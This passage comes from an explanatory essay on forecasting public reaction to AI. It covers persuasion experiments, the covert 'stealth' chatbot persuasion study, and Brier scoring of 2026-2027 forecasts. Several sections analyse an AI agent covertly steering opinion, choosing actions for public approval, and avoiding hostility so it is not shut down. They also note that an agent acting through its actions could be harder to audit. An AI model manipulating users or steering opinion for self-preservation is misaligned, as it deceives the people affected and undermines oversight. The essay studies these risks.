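A forecaster needs to know which response the agent is trying to change. An agent that wants a large protest could succeed by mobilising people who already agree with it, without changing the share of adults who support the cause.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with expert humans, participants were followed up five to ten months after the conversations. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

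If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The AI's effect was still about 15% of its original size, so it seems most of the change fades early and a small part lasts. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

In another experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the same people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

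These results describe people who had the conversation. If a tenth of the public had such a conversation and reacted as the participants did, national opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and by 0.2 points several months later. Nobody has shown whether repeated conversations would keep the effect at its original size or make it grow.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to popular commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

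For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which is within sampling error.

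One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive assistant had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, but by the end 40% still hadn't. Rarity isn't the only reason, though, because the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet their opinions didn't change any more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

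The experiment tested one restrained set of instructions, not a model trained to persuade or an agent that could choose among many kinds of action. It still shows that forecasters have to scale down survey results to account for how many people the AI reaches and what they are willing to discuss.

### How well can an agent predict people?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent agent can predict, just as it makes detailed weather forecasts useless after about ten days. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate.

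The limit is severe for long-range plans. If the error in predicting opinion doubles every week, an agent that measures current opinion a thousand times more accurately can predict it only about ten weeks further ahead. Cascades in which people copy one another would be especially hard to plan in advance.

An agent that wants to influence the public doesn't need to predict each person. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. If individual differences cancel out well enough for a human forecaster to predict the average response, the agent can also use that average to choose its actions.

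The agent can also correct its course as it goes. One reader of the post pointed out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, without predicting its whole path. An agent that checked opinion every week and adjusted its actions would need to predict only one week ahead. Another reader replied that this works only while the agent can keep intervening, so cutting off its access to people or to information about them would weaken its control.

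Another doubt is whether an agent could become much better at prediction by improving itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers an agent that starts with initial beliefs and updates them as data arrive. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can intelligently improve its initial beliefs only by learning from data, and getting more data requires interacting with the world.

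Benthall's argument is against a rapid explosion of intelligence, not against AI influencing people. He puts no upper limit on the benefit of data, and an AI system with millions of users could collect a great deal of it. Even polling would help. If an agent described each of its 100 options to 1,000 people, sampling error would be about 1.6 points. If responses varied by 5 points between options, r would be 0.95 and the agent would gain about 12 points. This assumes people react as they say they will, which they often don't. But even with an r of 0.3, the agent would gain almost 4 points, enough to mislead a forecaster who assumed it was choosing at random.

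### Rivals, users and auditors

Other people and AI systems may push in the opposite direction, which can make public opinion easier to forecast if the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose two agents each pick the best of 100 options, one to raise support for a policy and the other to lower it, and their effects add up. On average the effects cancel, and the typical error in predicting the combined effect is about 3 points, compared with about 7 if both agents had picked at random.

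If one side has 10,000 options instead of 100, support will move in its direction by almost 7 points on average. The forecaster then needs to know how much better one side is than the other. Judging by how the elite debaters did, human campaigners may be weak opponents in written debate, but they can meet people in person, and their friends and colleagues already trust them. The contest may also be uneven when both sides have equal access to AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that if both sides depend on the same companies' models, those companies can favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

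Users can also resist. DiGiuseppe and Robison report in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that AI persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. In the eight-week experiment, people with the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they didn't use it measurably less during the study, so their resistance came too late to stop the persuasion.

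Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch covert persuasion by a chatbot, because the persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Auditors could send the same questions every month and look for changes. An agent that influences opinion through its actions would be harder to audit. The parcel system's layoff plan might look like an ordinary business decision unless the auditors could also see the plans the system rejected.

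### Agents with other goals

Many AI systems have goals that don't depend on public opinion. Popularity wouldn't obviously help a system that checks mathematical proofs, for example, so a forecaster can reasonably assume that the system doesn't choose its actions for their effect on the public.

Public opinion can matter to an agent as a means to another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intermediate aims such as survival and acquiring resources are useful for a wide range of final goals. A parcel system whose only goal is fast delivery would deliver nothing if angry voters had it shut down, so it would have a reason to avoid public hostility, though not to become as popular as possible.

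Avoiding hostility changes the forecast less than seeking approval does. If responses have a standard deviation of 5 points, an agent with perfect foresight that rejects the worst-received tenth of its options raises the average response by only about 1 point. But it eliminates every response more than 6.4 points below the original average, which would otherwise happen one time in ten. A forecaster who relied on past frequencies would get the average nearly right but greatly overestimate the chance of a severe backlash.

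People or a training process can also select an agent's behaviour for the reaction it gets, even if the agent has no goal concerning the public. Developers commonly train language models on predictions of which answers people will prefer, and companies tend to keep the products that customers like. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether such selection has already been shaping the system's behaviour.

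## Scoring forecasts of public reaction, with a worked case

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest (2025) surveyed 421 people on how they expected AI to progress during 2025 and how they expected the public to respond. The questions covered five benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), OpenAI's own risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The last two measure how people respond to AI, so the results allow a rough comparison between forecasts of machines and forecasts of people.

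### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

The table compares the median forecast with the outcome, using figures from a review by the research group Epoch AI. The last column divides the forecasters' error by the error of a no-change forecast. A number below 1 means the forecasters did better.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error relative to no change |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
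| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.56 |
| Name technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 5.6 |

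OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. With these starting scores, the ratios are 0.77 and 0.04, so the forecasters still beat the no-change forecast on every benchmark.

They also beat it on revenue, but they expected only about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters seem to have doubled or tripled the starting value, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

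Salience was the only question on which the forecasters did worse than a forecast of no change. They expected technology to reach the level that education and crime had in Gallup's poll in early 2025, but it stayed below 1%. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the estimate was 1.15% for a version of the question titled *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. That was closer but still missed by about twice as much as the no-change forecast.

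Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 58% of the ranges for revenue, 73% for salience, and between 70% and 87% for the benchmarks. The average over the seven questions was 77%, which suggests good calibration, though the 111 ranges for revenue were all scored against the same outcome and so are closer to one test than to 111 separate tests.

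### Were people harder to predict than machines?

These results seem to count against the claim that people are easier to forecast than machines. The forecasters predicted the machines well, except on Cybench, but predicted the people badly.

However, a FrontierMath score is the share of several hundred problems that a model solves, so the forecasters didn't have to predict which problems it would solve or what steps it would take. The survey compared totals for machines with totals for people, and it did not test whether anyone could predict an opaque agent's particular actions.

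A bad forecast also doesn't show that a quantity is hard to predict. Salience was easy to predict in 2025, because anyone who repeated the previous figure would have been within about a quarter of a point. The forecasters missed because they expected a change that didn't happen. Epoch AI reports that some of those who gave the highest figures expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make public attention surge.

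They were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. Even Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall, overestimated salience. But *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that several staff at AI Futures Project, which published it, did better than most on this question, though they also work on AI full time.

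Revenue is stronger evidence against the claim. It is a total over many buyers, yet neither the forecasters nor the no-change forecast came close. Even a total is hard to predict when it multiplies several times a year, because a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in dollars.

Social scientists have had similar trouble with slower-moving quantities. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament in which 86 teams received past data and then predicted measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias month by month for a year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, including one that repeated the last value, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

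The teams that did better tended to know the subject and to use simple models and past data, which fits the 2025 survey. A forecaster who starts with the last value and makes small adjustments should usually beat one who starts with a story about what AI will do to society.

### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra published new forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with a median and a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. Such a range should contain the outcome 60% of the time.

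- **Salience:** 2%, with a range of 1% to 7%, in Gallup's December poll.
- **Net favourability** (the share who are optimistic about AI minus the share who are pessimistic): +4 points, with a range of −10 to +8.
- **Combined revenue** of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $110 billion a year, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

So far, the salience forecast again looks too high. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives monthly figures since March 2026, and Gallup's releases for July (Gallup (2026)) and May (Gallup (2026)) extend the series back to November 2025. The technology category stood at 1% in December 2025 and in April, August and September 2026, and below 0.5% in the other seven months. The September figure was therefore at the bottom of Cotra's range and equal to the no-change forecast.

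These figures are very coarse. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so the difference between a result of 1% and one below 0.5% is about six people. The monthly changes could easily be due to chance.

The favourability forecast is harder to score. Cotra based it on a David Shor poll in which optimists outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 points and 24% of people were unsure, and specified that the comparison should be with a poll using similar methods. In the five surveys that Roser compared, the positive share minus the negative share runs from −15 (Ipsos) to −43 (Pew), which is below Cotra's range in every case. But Just Capital's April survey was much more positive and would put the result above the range.

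None of these polls repeats Shor's question, so none can be used to score the forecast. A scorer who picks whichever poll is available can reach almost any verdict. The five surveys still suggest that +4 may be too high, which is a reason to change one's expectations, but the forecast should stay unscored until a similar poll appears.

AI Digest tried to avoid the problem in its 2026 survey by naming the source. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* is a matching question, on a play-money prediction market, about the net result in the last YouGov poll of the year. The starting value was −11, from an August 2025 poll (YouGov 2025) in which 25% thought the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks and 36% thought the reverse. Traders put a 61% chance on a result below −10.

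Wording can still decide the result under this rule, because the rule accepts a question about either benefits and drawbacks or positive and negative effects on society. A YouGov (2026) poll of 6–9 March 2026 found that 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects on society and 47% expected mostly or entirely negative ones, a net result of −31. About three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked about effects on society with different answer options, and 31% chose "very" or "somewhat" positive. Opinion is unlikely to have improved that much in three weeks.

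YouGov asked about AI's effects on society again on 5 November, in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), so the market will have at least one poll to use. But a trader who predicted opinion perfectly could still lose by wrongly guessing which version of the question would be the last of the year.

### The Brier score

Several of these forecasts are single numbers, which a scorer can compare with the outcome directly. A forecast such as "a 33% chance" needs a different measure. The usual one is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

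(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers.

The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The score they should expect is

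q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nothing they say affects the last term, so they do best by making the first term zero, which means stating p = q.

Another Manifold market, *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, gives a simple example. It would resolve "yes" if at least 13% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more good than harm, up from 12% in 2025. In December 2025, the market probability was 33%. Gallup later reported that the 2026 share was 9%, so the answer was "no" and the market's Brier score was 0.33², or about 0.11.

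That beats the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored, but it doesn't show much skill. If true opinion had stayed at 12% and the poll had a standard error of about 0.8 points, sampling error alone would have produced a result that rounds to 13% or more about 27% of the time. The market's 33% was close to that no-change forecast. Only 12 people had traded in the market.

A Brier score means little without a comparison, because some questions are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) makes the same point about the share of questions a forecaster gets right, since a high share is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

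The threshold matters too. In two questions about 2028 on the same Manifold page, traders gave AI a 59% chance of ranking at least as high as abortion among Gallup's most important problems and a 50% chance of being a top-three political issue. On Gallup's September 2026 list, technology was already tied with abortion at 1%, after being ahead in April, but it would have needed about 11% to enter the top three.

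### Scoring a scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, makes unusually specific predictions about the public. In the scenario, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and by October 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The scenario also puts net public approval of its leading AI company well below zero.

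A scenario doesn't state a probability for each event, so it has no Brier score. A scorer can only check whether the events happen. Checking the protest requires a crowd count for a single gathering in Washington. The 142 protests against data centres on one day in July 2026 would not qualify, even if their total attendance was higher. Approval is harder to check because the company, OpenBrain, is fictional. A scorer would have to choose a real company and a poll about it, ideally before seeing the results.

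The prediction of 20% can be checked against Gallup's series. The figure was 1% in September 2026, so it would have to rise about twentyfold in 13 months.

### A forecast for the end of 2027: fixing the questions

The rest of this section works through a forecast of Pew's measure of concern and Gallup's measure of salience. The starting values come from the polls, and most of the other inputs are judgements.

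**Concern.** Will at least 55% of US adults say they are more concerned than excited about AI in the latest Pew survey conducted in 2027 and published by 31 December 2027? If there is no such survey, the question is void.

Pew also surveyed Americans about AI in February 2026 but did not publish the questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), until June. A survey from autumn 2027 might therefore miss the publication deadline. Pew's last three readings came from June or August, so the deciding survey will probably take place in the summer.

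**Salience.** Will Gallup's category for the advancement of computers and technology average at least 2% over the four latest monthly polls available on 31 December 2027?

This follows the rule in Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, which matched the 2025 survey. If Gallup adds a separate category for AI, the scorer adds the two shares, or uses the larger one if the same people might be in both.

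The rule must also include a value for months when Gallup reports less than 0.5%. AI Digest's averages are consistent with counting these months as 0.5% and months with no mentions as zero. For example, three months below 0.5% and one at 1% average 0.625%, the outcome for 2025. The forecast here uses the same method, which probably overstates the true share slightly.

### Starting estimates and scenarios

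The starting estimate for concern is 52%, Pew's figure from June 2026. For salience it is 0.75%, the average from June to September 2026 of two months below 0.5% and two at 1%.

The three scenarios, introduced earlier, are a quiet year, a year with visible job losses, and a year with a major accident. A year counts as having job losses if at least three of five named newspapers report that AI caused 100,000 or more US layoffs within three months. It counts as an accident year if, as defined earlier, ten or more people die in one event. A year with both counts as an accident year.

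Every number in the next table is a judgement.

| Kind of year | Chance before Pew's survey | Concern | Chance in all of 2027 | Salience |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Quiet | 0.80 | 53%, spread 2 points | 0.60 | 0.9%, factor 1.6 |
| Visible job losses | 0.15 | 56%, spread 3 points | 0.30 | 1.5%, factor 2 |
| Major accident | 0.05 | 61%, spread 5 points | 0.10 | 3%, factor 2.5 |

The forecast for concern uses half the chances of job losses and an accident, because an event in October can't affect a survey from June. Its spread is the standard deviation of a normal distribution. Salience is so close to zero that it can't fall far but could easily double, so its spread is a multiplying factor. A factor of 2 means there is about a two-thirds chance that the outcome will be between half and twice the central value.

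The forecast for a quiet year is that concern rises by one point, because other polls have been getting more negative. Gallup's harm figure rose by 8 points in a year, and a September YouGov poll was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But Pew's own figure rose by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026, which is a reason to keep the increase small.

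In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that the share of workers who worry technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by 7 points in a year, to 27%. Pew's measure moved much less over roughly the same period, so in the table a year of large layoffs raises it by only 4 points. The effect on salience is modest because someone alarmed by layoffs may name unemployment as the top problem, which Gallup counts separately.

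The accident figure of 61% assumes a 9-point rise, which is below the average for the three past accidents discussed earlier because that average probably overstates the true effect. The effect on salience depends heavily on timing. An accident in November would dominate the last polls of the year, while attention to one in February might have mostly faded by September.

The chance that concern reaches 55% follows from the table. Pew rounds to whole numbers, so the true result has to be at least 54.5%. The probability of that is 0.23 in a quiet year, 0.69 in a year of job losses and 0.90 in an accident year. Weighting each by the chance of that kind of year gives

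0.80×0.23 + 0.15×0.69 + 0.05×0.90 = 0.33

For salience, the probabilities of reaching 2% are 0.045, 0.34 and 0.67, and the same calculation gives about 0.20.

### Widening the tails

The scenarios leave out people copying one another and an agent or company deliberately steering the reaction, either of which could move opinion much further. They also leave out whatever the forecaster failed to imagine. One way to allow for all of these is to give the scenarios 90% of the weight and a much wider distribution 10%.

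The wide distribution for concern is centred on the latest figure, 52%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It extends in both directions because a cascade would probably raise concern, while an AI system that selects its actions for public approval could lower it. The wide distribution for salience is centred on 1%, with a factor of 6. These numbers and the 10% weight are also judgements.

Past data give some support for a wide tail. One of the five changes in Pew's series was 14 points. On Gallup's list, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 39% in early September 2001 to 20% in October, after the attacks of 11 September shifted public concern.

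| Outcome | Scenarios alone | With wider tails |
|--|--|--|
| Concern at 47% or lower | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Concern at 55% or higher | 33% | 34% |
| Concern at 65% or higher | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Salience at 2% or higher | 20% | 21% |
| Salience at 10% or higher | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Salience at 20% or higher | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Widening the tails hardly changes the probabilities for the two main questions. The largest change is in the probability that concern falls by five points or more, which rises about twelvefold. Concern didn't fall in any of the three scenarios, so the first version of the forecast gave a fall almost no probability. Yet Gallup's measure of perceived harm fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2024, so a large fall is possible.

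The last row is about the level in *AI 2027*, averaged over four months. A forecaster who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly in 2027 would give a figure far higher than 0.6%.

The final forecasts are a 35% chance that concern reaches 55% and a 20% chance that salience reaches 2%. Both probabilities are rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points because the inputs don't justify more precision.

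### Which judgements matter most

The forecaster can change one input at a time to see where more research would help. If concern stayed at 52% in a quiet year instead of rising to 53%, the chance of reaching 55% would fall from 34% to 25%. Doubling the chance of an accident before Pew's survey would raise it from 34% to only 37%. So the forecaster would learn more from studying the recent drift in opinion than from trying to predict accidents.

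For salience, by contrast, what AI systems do during the year matters more, as the earlier ranking of targets suggested. Doubling the chance of visible job losses would raise the chance of reaching 2% from 21% to 29%. Lowering the central value for a quiet year from 0.9% to 0.75% would reduce it by less than two percentage points.

A simpler no-change forecast for concern provides another check. With the typical error of 1.4 points from the last three years, it gives a 4% chance of reaching 55%. With the 6.4-point error from Pew's whole series, it gives 35%, the same as the worked forecast, so the scenarios' result is not surprising. The scenarios mainly show what the forecaster would have to believe to justify 35%, and which beliefs to revise if 2027 begins badly.

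### Scoring the forecast

Suppose 2027 is quiet, with Pew reporting 53% and Gallup's average at 0.8%, so neither threshold is reached. Or suppose layoffs spread, Pew reports 57% and Gallup's average is 3%, so both are reached. The table gives the Brier scores in each case. The comparison is a no-change forecast based on recent errors, with a 4% chance of reaching the threshold for concern and a 1% chance for salience. The 1% is a judgement, because the series contains very few past changes.

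| Forecast | Stated chance | Score in the quiet year | Score in the year of layoffs |
|--|--|--|--|
| Concern, worked forecast | 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Concern, no change | 4% | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Salience, worked forecast | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Salience, no change | 1% | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Average, worked forecast | | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Average, no change | | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The worked forecast scores worse than the no-change forecast in a quiet year, which is more likely than a year of layoffs. A quiet year wouldn't prove the worked forecast wrong, since an event with a 35% chance should fail to happen about two times in three, and a year of layoffs wouldn't prove it right.

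The extra work improves the expected score only if it brings the forecast closer to the true chance, because that score depends on the squared distance between the two. For concern, the halfway point between 4% and 35% is 19.5%, so the worked forecast is better if the true chance is higher than that. For salience, the halfway point is 10.5%.

Two questions are too few to show which method is better, especially as one shock could determine both outcomes. With independent questions like the one about concern, each with a true chance of 35%, it would take about 40 before the worked forecast's average advantage was twice its standard error. Questions about AI's reception tend to share shocks, so the real number would be higher. A forecaster should spread the questions over several years and countries.

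The Brier score is even less informative about the tails. The scenarios alone gave a 1.2% chance of concern reaching 65%, and the wider tails raised it to 2.2%. If concern did reach 65%, the two forecasts would score 0.98 and 0.96, although one gave the event almost twice the probability. Otherwise, their scores would differ by less than 0.001. A logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates such forecasts more clearly, but extreme years will be too rare for anyone to learn much from it.

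AI forecasting systems have made it cheaper to collect a large set of forecasts. Astral Codex Ten judged in July 2026 that the best of them were about as good as the best human forecasters, and paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. At that price, 40 questions would cost $320. But these systems have a shorter record on strange events that affect a whole society. A forecaster who asks one system all 40 questions may also get the same mistake in all 40 answers.
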